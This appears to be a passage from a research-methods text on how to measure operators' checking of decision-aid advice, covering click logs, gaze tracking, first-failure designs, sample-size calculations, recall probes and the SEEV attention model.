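The study of carbon and bonus information uses a score that also works here, which is the time spent on one kind of information minus the time spent on the other, divided by the total. If the operator in the example looked at the advice for 1,480 milliseconds and at the open readings for 720, the score is (720 − 1,480) / 2,200, or about −0.35. A score of −1 means the operator looked only at the advice, and +1 means only at the raw data. Because the score is a ratio, it can be used to compare fast and slow readers, but it does not show whether they read the necessary sources.

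A combined study still requires participants to make the extra effort of clicking, and it adds the expense of an eye tracker. If the budget is small, the researcher can log everyone's clicks and track the eyes of a randomly chosen subgroup. The researcher can then estimate how often people open readings without looking at them, but can't identify who did so in the rest of the sample.

### Choosing a method in three settings

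The researcher should start with the list of necessary sources and ask what an operator normally has to do to see each one. The choice of measure then depends on the answer and on whether the study takes place in a laboratory, a full simulator or a system already in use.

In a laboratory microworld (a small simulation such as the life-support task), the researcher controls the display. Clicks are the best starting point for studying which sources people consult. An open display with eye tracking is better for studying how salience affects checking, or how often people look when looking takes almost no effort. If a likely explanation for errors is that people open a reading without taking it in, the researcher should combine the two methods.

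In a full simulator, such as a replica cockpit, gaze is usually the better choice, because covering the instruments would disrupt the way trained operators scan them. Before the study, the researcher should compare the tracker's error with the spacing of the instruments. If two instruments are too close together for the tracker to distinguish, the study can report that an operator looked at the pair, but not which one. Operators may already have to act to see some information, such as by calling up a page on a display, and the simulator can log those actions as well.

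In a deployed system with only software logs, the conclusions depend on which sources leave a record when someone opens them. If a recruiter has to open a candidate's CV in a separate window and the log shows no opening, the recruiter probably did not check it there, but may have read a printed copy or asked a colleague. If the CV appears automatically beside the aid's score, the log can't show whether the recruiter checked it, so the researcher should score that source as unknown. Hiding the CV until the recruiter clicks on it would create a record, but would make checking harder in a system where mistakes affect real people.

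A small eye-tracking study with volunteers who use the same software can help interpret such logs. If the volunteers open 40 documents and look at only 30 of them long enough to read the relevant part, about a quarter of the openings in the main log may not be real checks. The true share could be higher, because volunteers who know their eyes are being tracked may read more carefully than usual.

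## Scheduling the aid's wrong advice

Every piece of advice produces a record of whether the operator checked it, but the operator can make a commission error only when the advice is wrong. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 participants each received 18 correct diagnoses and then one wrong one. The click log therefore covers 756 correct diagnoses, while the error rate is based on 42 decisions.

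Researchers could collect more errors by making the aid fail more often. But people who discover that the aid has failed may treat it differently from then on, which would affect how they respond to a second wrong diagnosis. Researchers therefore often use a first-failure design, in which the aid works correctly for some time and then fails once. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute some over-reliance to a long period of correct operation before the first failure.

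### Why the first failure is different

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of the participants who had only heard that the aid could fail missed the first silent fault. Only 22% missed the second, after they had learned from the first that the alarm could fail. Averaging the two rates to about 51% would hide how much a single failure can change detection.

In the flight task, too, the average number of wrong directives that participants followed does not show whether they followed nearly all of the early ones and few of the later ones.

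People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 73 people as they monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. Trust fell among those who detected the failures and rose among those who did not.

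If a participant overlooks the aid's first failure, the aid seems to have worked on that trial, so the second failure is effectively the first for that participant. In the life-support simulation, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red, so participants find out about the error even if they followed the advice, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong reading of an image may never find out. In tasks like the radiologist's, the researcher has to decide whether to reveal the error, and should record who noticed it.

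Participants who detected the false alarm also moved their eyes in a more complex pattern during the two minutes centred on it. But half of that period comes after the false alarm, when people who had noticed something odd would naturally look around more. Only gaze from before the false alarm can show whether more complex scanning helped them detect it.

### What to decide before the first session

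A researcher who plans the aid's first failure has to decide how many correct trials come before it, whether to warn participants, whether they should already have experienced a failure, and whether the aid will miss a fault or misdiagnose one.

If the wrong advice comes too early, participants may still be checking out of curiosity or to practise the task. Later, they have had time to form habits but are also more tired and more skilled. Placing the wrong advice in the last trial keeps it from affecting any others, but this works only if participants can't guess that the end is near.

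Warning participants to check the aid's advice strengthens the case for calling incomplete checking complacent, but may also lead some to watch for a trick. Any exact reliability the researcher states should match the schedule. Participants told that the aid is right 95% of the time may decide, after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, that a wrong one is due.

### Varying the failure history

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues varied both the length of the run of correct advice and the students' earlier experience of the aid failing. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. All used the version of the aid that carries out the repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis, and all heard that it was highly but not perfectly reliable.

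Two groups worked for one 30-minute block, in which the aid gave five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. The other two worked for four blocks, with 20 correct diagnoses before the critical one. For one group in each pair, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, so the critical failure was the second they encountered. Reichenbach and colleagues report that all the groups were told to expect five blocks so that nobody could anticipate the real end.

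The number of people who followed the critical wrong diagnosis was as follows:

| Correct diagnoses before the critical one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Earlier experience of a failure made a significant difference, but the length of the correct run did not. Among people with no such experience, errors were less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the reverse of what growing complacency would produce. But people given the longer run also had four times as much practice, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the aid's reliability. To separate the effects of practice and reliability, a researcher could have everyone handle 20 faults and introduce the aid either at the start or only for the last five.

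Manzey and colleagues tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked for four blocks. Before each block and at the end, participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. The rating was part of a longer questionnaire, to disguise which question mattered. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell after the critical failure to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and had still not recovered after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that failure. The second failure reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

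When the aid was right, participants who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary sources, compared with 92.0% in the other group. The difference lasted through all four blocks, even though the first group's trust recovered. A researcher who inferred checking from trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

There are at least two explanations for this. The early failure may have taught participants that checking was worthwhile, or it may have shown them that the experimenters were planting errors. The second lesson would matter much less at work, where nobody normally plants errors. Researchers could ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, and see whether the difference remains among those who did not suspect planted errors.

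### How little one critical trial establishes

With only one critical decision per person, the error rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 9 errors among 44 people is about 11% to 35% by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. For 2 errors among 44 people, it is about 1% to 15%. The difference between the two rates could plausibly be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

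Even the conclusion that experience helps depends on very few people. Manzey and colleagues used a chi-square test and reported p < .03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p = .049. If one more person with earlier failure experience had followed the wrong diagnosis, neither result would have been significant at the 5% level.

The finding that the length of the correct run made no difference is weaker still. Among participants who had not experienced an earlier failure, 27% erred after five correct diagnoses and 14% after 20. The interval for this difference runs from a fall of 36 percentage points to a rise of 11, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in errors.

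To plan a comparison of two error rates p₁ and p₂ with one critical trial per person, a researcher can estimate the number of people needed in each group as

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Error rates to distinguish | People needed per group |
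|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 76 |
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 30% and 20% | 294 |
| 20% and 15% | 906 |

With 44 people per group, as in the comparison above, a study has only about a 57% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 5%.

Measuring checking takes far fewer people because each person contributes many observations. In the two groups that worked for four blocks, 3 of 22 and 2 of 22 people followed the critical diagnosis, yet the click log showed a significant difference in checking between the same groups. If a study can recruit only a few dozen participants, checking while the aid is right is the better main outcome, and the wrong diagnosis can serve as a secondary one. The study still needs to include the wrong diagnosis because five of the 11 people who erred had opened every necessary source.

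A study with only one wrong diagnosis also can't show whether its results would hold for other wrong diagnoses, however many participants it has. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it violated a requirement but still passed the tests participants could run. The share of people who found and fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

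If every participant gets the same wrong diagnosis, the error rate may reflect that particular fault more than the aid or the people. This may partly explain why error rates varied so much between the life-support experiments. Researchers can avoid relying on a single fault by preparing several and assigning each participant one at random.

### Missed faults and false diagnoses

A missed fault and a false diagnosis test different kinds of checking, because only the false diagnosis comes with an alarm that prompts the operator to check. This difference could explain why twice as many people identified the false alarm as the miss in *Near-Perfect Automation*. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) also distinguishes the two at the first failure, associating incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

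In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, exposure to silent faults during training did not make participants test diagnoses more thoroughly, and the order of the later failures strengthens that result. By the time the false diagnosis came, all participants had been exposed to silent faults, and about 80% had detected the one just before it. Even so, 17 of the 23 participants analyzed followed the false diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from the two training groups. Those who had missed silent faults were no more likely than others to follow it.

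Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people are supposed to check. For researchers, "has experienced a failure" therefore describes a participant's history too vaguely, because someone who has experienced ten missed alarms may still respond to a false diagnosis as if it were the first failure.

The experiment cannot rule out that experience of missed alarms affects how people check diagnoses. With only about a dozen people in each group, it could have failed to detect even a fairly large difference in commission errors.

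### When each person can be surprised only once

Another experiment with the life-support simulation, published in 2011, tested whether sleep loss makes operators rely more on an aid. Thirty-two engineering students took part in two sessions a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The other ran from 4 to 8 a.m., when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students had the day session first. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in each session and one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second, so everyone had seen 36 correct diagnoses before the wrong one.

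Because the students checked diagnoses in both sessions, the researchers could compare each person's checking when sleepy and when rested. The students opened 97% of the necessary sources at night and 92% during the day, and spent 22.7 seconds checking at night and 19.6 during the day. Each student could meet the aid's first wrong diagnosis in only one session, so the researchers compared errors between two groups of 16. Seven students followed the wrong diagnosis during the day, and one did at night.

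Sleepy operators therefore checked more, although one might have expected them to save effort. The researchers suggest that the students were compensating for a higher risk of mistakes, or trying to stay awake by keeping busy. The drawback of the extra checking was that responses to the radio-link icon became slower over the night session.

The difference in errors is less certain than the difference in checking. The 95% intervals are 23% to 67% for the day and 1% to 28% for the night, so they overlap slightly. Students who received the wrong diagnosis at night had also first used the aid while rested, whereas the others had first used it while sleepy. If the state in which students learned to use the aid affected their later checking, that would look like an effect of sleep loss. Giving some students the wrong diagnosis in the first session would help separate the two effects, but the study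 would need more people.

The click log helped identify who would err. Across all aided faults in the second session, including the last, the seven people misled during the day opened 75.5% of the necessary sources, compared with 94.9% for the nine who caught the error. The seven also checked less as the session went on, while the others remained careful.

### Rare failures or enough data

Real aids may be wrong once in hundreds or thousands of cases, and a laboratory study can't easily reproduce that. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues presented about five faults every half hour. At that pace, an aid that is right 95% of the time would take 10 hours to give five wrong diagnoses, and an aid that is right 99.9% of the time would take about 100 hours to give one.

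Some researchers accept more frequent failures instead. Foroughi and colleagues set reliability as low as 70% in their earlier study of three automated displays. Such a design can show how people divide attention among aids they know to be imperfect, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to an aid that had never failed before.

Extra failures also provide less information than their number suggests, because the same people tend to make the same errors. If n people each receive m wrong diagnoses, and the correlation between a person's errors is ρ, the data are worth about

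nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With 44 people, five wrong diagnoses each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 220 / 2.2 = 100. Five times as many failures therefore provide only 2.3 times as much information. Even this assumes that people continue to behave as they did before the first failure.

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of each person's six tasks. Two attempts had silent defects, two had defects that made the visible tests fail, and two were correct. This schedule produced 71 usable results for silent defects from only 36 people. But participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the other three. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The feedback may have made them more careful, though practice could account for some of the improvement.

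The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The effect faded much sooner than in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where participants checked 20 correct diagnoses almost completely after one early failure. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. The failures in the two experiments also differed. A visible test failure may teach people to watch for failed tests, which would not help them find a defect that passes the tests.

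Researchers can also vary the number of failures. The preregistered study *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who see one, three or five errors, on easy or hard tasks. The researchers predicted that more errors would reduce use of the AI, especially on easy tasks, where errors are more surprising. The study records how much participants bid for the AI, which measures reliance rather than checking. Adding a click log to the same design would show how quickly checking changes as failures accumulate, so researchers would not have to assume that it stays constant.

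Researchers can also vary how often operators experience the aid's failures while keeping its reliability in the main task the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people classified images of white blood cells, looking for a rare type. The researchers kept that type equally rare in the main stream of images and varied how common it was in a separate stream that gave feedback. A study of decision aids could likewise keep wrong advice rare in the main task and vary how common it is in practice cases with feedback. Any difference in checking during the main task would then be due to the practice cases. However, this design does not produce more critical trials.

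Planting errors in real work could keep them rare while still producing a large sample. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organizations secretly alter an AI system's advice from time to time to see whether staff notice, much as companies send fake scam emails to test their employees. If 500 employees each met one planted error in a year and 20% followed it, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. However, the employees would have to be unaware of the drills, and news of the first few would probably spread.

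Someone may act on the planted advice. Hunter and colleagues would limit unannounced drills to work where the investigator can step in before serious harm occurs, and would use a separate training environment for other work. They also recommend telling people about the drill afterwards, partly because those who discover that they were tricked may start rejecting good advice. Debriefing protects staff and their clients, but debriefed staff cannot be used again to measure the response to a first failure.

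## Telling apart not looking, looking without seeing, and overruling

When an operator follows wrong advice, a researcher can narrow down the cause by asking three questions, which Manzey and colleagues developed over their two experiments:

1. Did the operator inspect every necessary source before deciding?
2. Did the checking slow down when the raw data contradicted the advice?
3. When the task stopped straight after the decision, could the operator report the contradiction?

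A click log or gaze record shows whether the operator inspected the readings. Judging whether the operator went through them too quickly requires a baseline, such as how long the same operator usually spends on each reading when the advice is correct. Researchers can ask each operator about the contradiction between the readings and the advice only once, because the question has to come as a surprise. An operator who expects a memory test will start memorizing readings.

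| Every necessary source inspected? | Slower than usual? | Contradiction reported? | Most likely explanation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Not looking, unless a source that the operator did open contradicted the advice |
| Yes | No | No | Looking without seeing |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Overruling |
| Yes | No | Yes | Overruling without hesitation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unclear; the operator may have noticed a problem and later misremembered it |

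The exception in the first row matters because one reading can be enough to refute a diagnosis, as the valve example showed. An operator who opens only the tank level, which is falling, and still orders the valve repair has checked incompletely, but "not looking" is the wrong explanation because the contradictory reading was on the screen. For each wrong diagnosis, the researcher should therefore list the readings that contradict it as well as those needed for a complete check. Manzey and colleagues classified errors by whether the check was complete, so their counts of incomplete checks may include people who opened a contradictory reading.

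### Errors after complete checks

In the first experiment, 18 people followed the wrong diagnosis. They were spread fairly evenly over the three versions of the aid, with six, seven and five in groups of 14. Of the 18, seven had checked incompletely and 11 completely. Even if all 24 of the other participants checked completely, people who did so caught the error in at most 24 of 35 cases, or 69%.

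The true figure may be lower, because Manzey and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 people who caught the error had checked completely. If only 15 had, then 15 of the 26 people who checked completely caught the error (58%), as did 9 of the 16 who checked incompletely (56%), so opening the remaining readings would have made almost no difference. The data may be closer to this second case, since people who caught the error and people who followed it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened, although a comparison of 24 people with 18 could easily miss a real difference.

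Some of the 11 may have erred because they did not know how to interpret what they had opened. Lack of knowledge could explain a few of the 18 errors, but probably not most of them. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. With the same error rate, about three of the 42 aided participants would have misread the evidence. However, 14 people are too few to rule out a much higher error rate.

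### Time per reading

Manzey and colleagues then compared how long participants spent on each reading they opened. Those who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent much longer per reading on that trial than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed it spent about as long as usual. The two groups had not differed in the earlier blocks, so those who caught the error were not simply slower readers.

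Manzey and colleagues inferred that the people who caught the error had noticed a mismatch and stopped to examine it, while the others continued their routine without taking in the values. They compare this failure with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe the best-known demonstration. Viewers followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half of them missed an unexpected event in the same place, such as a "gorilla" walking through.

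The timing result may have a simpler explanation, though. The obvious way to calculate time per reading from a click log is to divide verification time by the number of readings opened. But if the operator rejects the aid's diagnosis, verification time also includes the time spent working out the real fault.

Suppose two operators usually open four readings in 16 seconds, or four seconds per reading. On the critical trial, both do the same, but one then accepts the diagnosis while the other rejects it and spends eight more seconds finding the right repair. The second operator's time per reading rises to 24 / 4 = 6 seconds, even though both looked at the readings for equally long. Rejecting the advice may therefore cause some of the slowdown among people who caught the error.

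A researcher can avoid this by measuring the time from when the operator opens the contradictory reading to their next action, and comparing it with the same interval on trials where that reading agreed with the advice. If the operator opens the contradictory reading last, this interval will still include the time needed to choose a repair, so an eye tracker is better because it can show how long the operator looked at the reading itself.

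The comparison also combined everyone who followed the wrong diagnosis, including people who had checked incompletely and may never have opened a contradictory reading. Suppose that people who caught the error slowed by two seconds per reading, and that five of the 11 complete checkers noticed the conflict and slowed by the same amount, but then sided with the aid. The average slowdown across all 18 people who erred would be 5 × 2 / 18, or about 0.6 seconds, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Some people may therefore have overruled the readings even though the group as a whole showed no slowdown.

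A short look does not prove inattention either. An operator who is sure that the aid is right may read a contradictory value correctly and dismiss it at once. Mumaw and Billman also note that short fixations may be a sign of expertise in pilots, who may need less time to extract the same information as their skill grows. Comparing operators with their own earlier trials accounts for differences in skill, but it does not distinguish quick dismissal from inattention.

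Time per reading is also a poor way to classify one person's error by what the operator saw, and is more useful for comparing groups. If an operator usually takes four seconds per reading, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, a trial at five seconds per reading is 1.25 standard deviations above average. Ordinary variation would produce a trial at least that slow about one time in ten.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

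Manzey and colleagues accepted that the timing data were not conclusive, and in their second experiment they asked participants directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The participant then answered a questionnaire about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to test it, and how the critical readings related to one another. The last question mattered because similar faults differ in how the readings relate, so a participant could remember every reading they had opened and still have missed the evidence.

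The two experiments produced the following counts:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the critical wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had checked incompletely | 7 | 6 |
| Had checked completely | 11 | 5 |
| Had checked completely but could not report correctly what they had opened | Not asked | 4 |
| Had checked completely and could report the contradiction | Not asked | 1 |

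Of the four people who could not correctly report what they had opened, three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although they had opened both, according to the log. The one participant who knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis could not clearly explain why they had followed the aid.

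Complete checking seems to have worked better in this experiment. Participants who checked completely caught the error in at most 77 of 82 cases (94%), compared with at most 69% in the first experiment. Half of the participants had already seen the aid fail, which explains at most part of the difference. Among the 44 who had not, 35 caught the error and at most five of the other nine had checked completely, so the upper limit for this group is still at least 88%. These are only upper limits, but most participants who caught the error had probably checked completely, since participants in this experiment opened well over 90% of the necessary readings while the aid was right. The stricter entry test may have helped, or this wrong diagnosis may have been easier to catch.

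### How far to trust the recall answers

People forget readings they took in, so the researcher needs to know how often. Of the 77 participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four (about 5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. At that rate, one would expect about 0.3 failures among the five people who checked completely but followed the aid, but there were four. If recall were unrelated to catching the error, at least four of the eight failures would fall among those five people only about once in 5,000 times.

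The 77 are an imperfect comparison because they had noticed a conflict and worked out what it meant, which gave them a good reason to remember the readings. Someone who reads a value attentively but sees nothing unusual in it may forget it within seconds. Poor recall therefore suggests a person did not notice the conflict, but it is weaker evidence that they never took in the value.

Memory can also change to fit a decision. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots used to highly computerized cockpits on simulated flights with automation failures. One failure was a false warning of an engine fire. All the pilots shut down the engine, and 67% later recalled a confirming sign that had not been there.

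Most of these pilots would seem, from their accounts alone, to have checked the warning and found support for it. A click log or gaze record would show whether they had looked where the sign should have been, but not when the false memory formed. The pilots may have seen what they expected at the time, or filled in the missing sign later when describing how they had made the decision.

The same uncertainty applies to the three people who remembered a normal nitrogen flow. They may have looked at the flow meter without taking in the value, then inferred what it must have shown when they answered the questionnaire. Or they may have read the low value, decided to trust the aid instead, and later remembered a value that fitted their decision. Manzey and colleagues asked their questions immediately, which left less time for memories to change, but they could still have changed.

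If all four people with poor recall had overruled the readings, overruling would account for five of the 11 errors instead of one. Even if the classification is right, the counts are small. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 2% to 38% for one in 11 and about 15% to 65% for four in 11. The experiment provides good evidence that some people open everything they need, follow wrong advice, and cannot correctly report what they opened, but it does not establish whether this is more common than overruling.

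### A better recall test

Some of these problems come from the choice of question. Participants who remember the aid's diagnosis can work out what the flow should have been, so their answer about whether the flow was normal may come from the diagnosis instead of the flow meter. The researcher can add a question that the diagnosis does not help to answer. For example, the tank level could be 48% for some participants and 62% for others, with both values equally compatible with the diagnosis. Participants who took in the level should be able to choose the right value from the two, while those who did not would be right about half the time.

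The researcher can also stop the simulation for some randomly chosen participants on a trial where the aid is right. Their answers would show how well people remember readings that they opened routinely and that agreed with the advice. If these participants choose the right tank level 90% of the time, but people who followed the wrong diagnosis after a complete check choose it only 55% of the time, ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference. Asking whether the flow was normal would be useless on a trial where the aid is right, because people who took in nothing could infer the answer from the diagnosis.

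Mumaw and Billman recommend asking some questions during the task as well. The researcher briefly hides the display and asks the pilot for a current value, such as airspeed. In an explicit verification procedure, the researcher could similarly ask for a value as soon as the reading closes, before the operator makes a decision that could alter their memory of it. But saying the value aloud may make the operator notice the contradiction, so errors on these trials should not count towards the normal error rate.

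Another option is to have operators describe what they notice as they work. Pilots already call out modes and altitudes to each other, so recording these callouts adds no artificial task. If an operator said "flow low" and then ordered a repair for a fault that does not reduce the flow, that would be strong evidence that they had seen the value. Because people do not say everything they notice, silence would be only weak evidence that an operator had missed it.

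### Looking at the right place on other displays

An experiment with a different kind of display provides some evidence of looking without seeing. *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (Duley, Westerman and colleagues, 1997), cited by Manzey and colleagues, placed an automated task on top of another task that participants had to watch. Participants still monitored the automation poorly. Because the tasks overlapped, participants were unlikely to have been looking at a different part of the screen, but the experiment does not show that they fixated a particular value at the moment it mattered.

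Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why pilots can look at something without attending to it. Sometimes pilots are thinking about a holiday or a family problem, or listening to a complicated radio message. A check can also become so routine that the pilot sees the expected setting instead of the real one. Mumaw and Billman cite the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check missed that the wing flaps were not correctly set for take-off.

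Daydreaming may be more likely to cause failures in routine monitoring than errors after an alarm. Mumaw and Billman cite research that found pilots may be able to suppress daydreaming when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. An alarm with a diagnosis signals such a period. In the life-support simulation, another task is a more likely distraction, such as remembering that the next carbon dioxide entry is due.

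### When the operator sees the value but misunderstands it

An operator may also read a value correctly and remember it, but not realize that it contradicts the advice. The usual classification into not looking, looking without seeing, and overruling has no category for this.

In their Boeing 747-400 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens combined eye tracking with observations of what pilots did. In one part of the flight, the researchers put the automation into a mode that would keep the aircraft at cruising altitude when it should have started to descend. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 fixated the wrong mode on the display but did not change it.

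Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which makes deliberate overruling unlikely. But they could have been surprised either because they had not taken in the name of the mode or because they had read it and did not know what the mode would do. Sarter and colleagues therefore also asked the pilots how each mode behaves. A pilot who fixated the mode, could name it afterwards and wrongly believed that the aircraft would descend needs better training or a clearer mode name, because looking more often would not correct that belief.

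Mumaw and Billman describe a chain of steps in which a pilot fixates a value, becomes aware of it, understands it, predicts what will happen and acts. Each step needs its own measure. When a pilot does not act, a researcher can use gaze to test fixation, a question about the displayed value to test awareness, and a question about how the system works to test understanding. A correct action is the best evidence that the whole chain worked, but Mumaw and Billman still recommend measuring the earlier steps, because a pilot can do the right thing without fully understanding why.

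In a study with an explicit verification procedure, the researcher can test understanding by giving participants the critical readings on paper after the session, without the aid's diagnosis, and asking which fault the readings indicate. If a participant who followed the wrong diagnosis chooses the same fault on paper, misunderstanding is a good explanation for the error. Manzey and colleagues considered misunderstanding unlikely in their experiments because participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The results of the group without an aid support this view, but a paper test would have provided evidence about each person who erred.

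### Whether gaze can predict a wrong decision

If looking without seeing left a different gaze record from careful reading, researchers could detect it without interrupting anyone. In *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making*, Vachon and Tremblay tested how much eye measures reveal about decisions in a simulated radar task. Twenty students classified aircraft without a decision aid. For each aircraft, they had to find five relevant items in a list of 11 and count how many were threatening. An aircraft was non-hostile if the count was zero or one, uncertain if it was two or three, and hostile if it was four or five.

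Vachon and Tremblay recorded how far the eyes travelled, how long they fixated on the relevant items and how much the pupils changed in size. Over 9,719 decisions, these measures together explained about 78% of the variation in decision time but only 0.6% in accuracy. A statistical model that used them to predict whether each decision was correct classified all 452 wrong decisions as correct.

The result for decision time is less impressive than it seems, because people usually move their eyes further and look longer at the relevant items when they take longer to decide. Vachon and Tremblay acknowledge that this result may seem obvious. The result for accuracy is more relevant here, since it suggests that how long and how extensively people look is almost useless for telling right decisions from wrong ones.

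The task may have made accuracy especially hard to predict. Participants were right about 95% of the time, which left few errors for the measures to explain. Many oversights also had no effect on the answer. If an aircraft has three threatening signs and the participant overlooks one, the count falls to two and the answer is still "uncertain". Overlooking one sign changes the answer only when the true count is two or four. The measures also combined all five relevant items, so they could not show whether a participant had skipped the one that mattered. A fairer test would compare the items a participant fixated for each aircraft with the items needed to classify it.

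People whose pupils were larger relative to their baseline did tend to make fewer mistakes, perhaps because they put in more effort. Across the 20 participants, the three eye measures explained about 46% of the variation in accuracy, almost all of it through pupil size. With so few people, the strength of this relationship is very uncertain. A researcher also couldn't use it to identify which of a person's decisions were wrong, or whether that person had looked at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

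### Finding out whether an operator overruled the data

Only one participant in the second life-support experiment clearly overruled the data, but Skitka's scenario study shows how a preference for an aid might work when people have read both sources. The students who chose between the flight computer and the engine gauges favoured neither on average. But two scores were especially common, one corresponding to following the computer in 12 of the 18 choices and the other to following the gauges in 12.

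Students could get exactly these scores by following the more reliable source in each choice and always breaking ties the same way. By the stated percentages, the computer was more reliable in six of the choices, the gauges in six, and the two were equally reliable in the other six. A student who sided with the computer in every tie would therefore choose it 12 times, and the same goes for the gauges. Other strategies could produce the same scores, but if these students used this one, they favoured the computer or the gauges only when it made no difference to their chance of being right.

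An operator who overrules a reading may believe that the aid is at least as reliable as the gauge. In the life-support simulation, sensors can fail, so a participant who sees an unexpected flow value might blame the flow meter. Researchers can check for this by asking participants how reliable they think the aid and each reading are. If someone believes that the aid is right 98% of the time and the flow meter 90%, it is reasonable, given those beliefs, to follow the aid, and correcting the estimates is a better remedy than telling them to check more often.

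A direct test is to show participants the contradictory reading again immediately after the recall questions, next to the aid's diagnosis, and ask whether they want to keep their decision. Someone who knowingly overruled the reading should usually keep it, while someone who had not taken in the value has a reason to change it. Some people will change their answer only because being asked makes them think they made a mistake. The researcher can estimate how many by asking the same question of participants who have just accepted a correct diagnosis. If 10% of these participants change their decision, compared with 80% of those who followed a wrong diagnosis, most of the second group had probably not weighed the contradictory reading when they decided.

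## How the salience of contradicting information changes checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 conjecture concerned the salience of the contradicting information, but the advice can also be more or less salient. A red "blocked valve" banner may draw the operator's eyes before the operator has any reason to look at a small grey flow reading. If operators check more after a redesign that both dims the banner and brightens the reading, the researcher can't tell which change caused the increase.

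A researcher can separate the effect of the message's salience from that of the flow reading's salience by building four versions of the same display. The aid's message is either steady grey or flashing red, and the border around the flow reading either stays plain or flashes for a second when the alarm starts. The wording of the message and the value of the reading are the same in all four versions.

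The border has to flash at every alarm, even when the flow agrees with the diagnosis. If it flashed only when the two conflicted, participants could learn to reject the advice whenever they saw flashing, without reading the flow. The experiment would then test a second decision aid instead of salience. The numerals stay the same because changing them could make the value easier to read, which would reduce the effort of checking it. The researcher can test whether the border affects reading by timing some participants who are told to read the flow. They should take equally long with either border.

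### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues have been developing a model of where people look since 2001. It is called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give its formula as

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V,

where P(AOI) is the probability that the operator attends to a particular area of interest. The capital letters on the right describe the display and the task:

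- S is the salience of an event in the area, such as a flashing light.
- EF is the effort of moving attention there from the area the operator is looking at now.
- EX is expectancy, or how often the operator expects something to happen there. Modellers usually substitute the actual rate of events, much as Senders used bandwidth.
- V is value. For each task, the modeller multiplies the task's importance by the area's relevance to it, then adds up the results.

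The lower-case letters are weights that determine how strongly each term influences the operator.

Gore and colleagues built the model into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates people working with equipment, so they needed numbers for each term. Salience runs from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for flashing. Effort is the angle between the two areas divided by 90 degrees, capped at 1. The analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, and the software converts these ratings to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The analyst rates importance and relevance on the same four levels.

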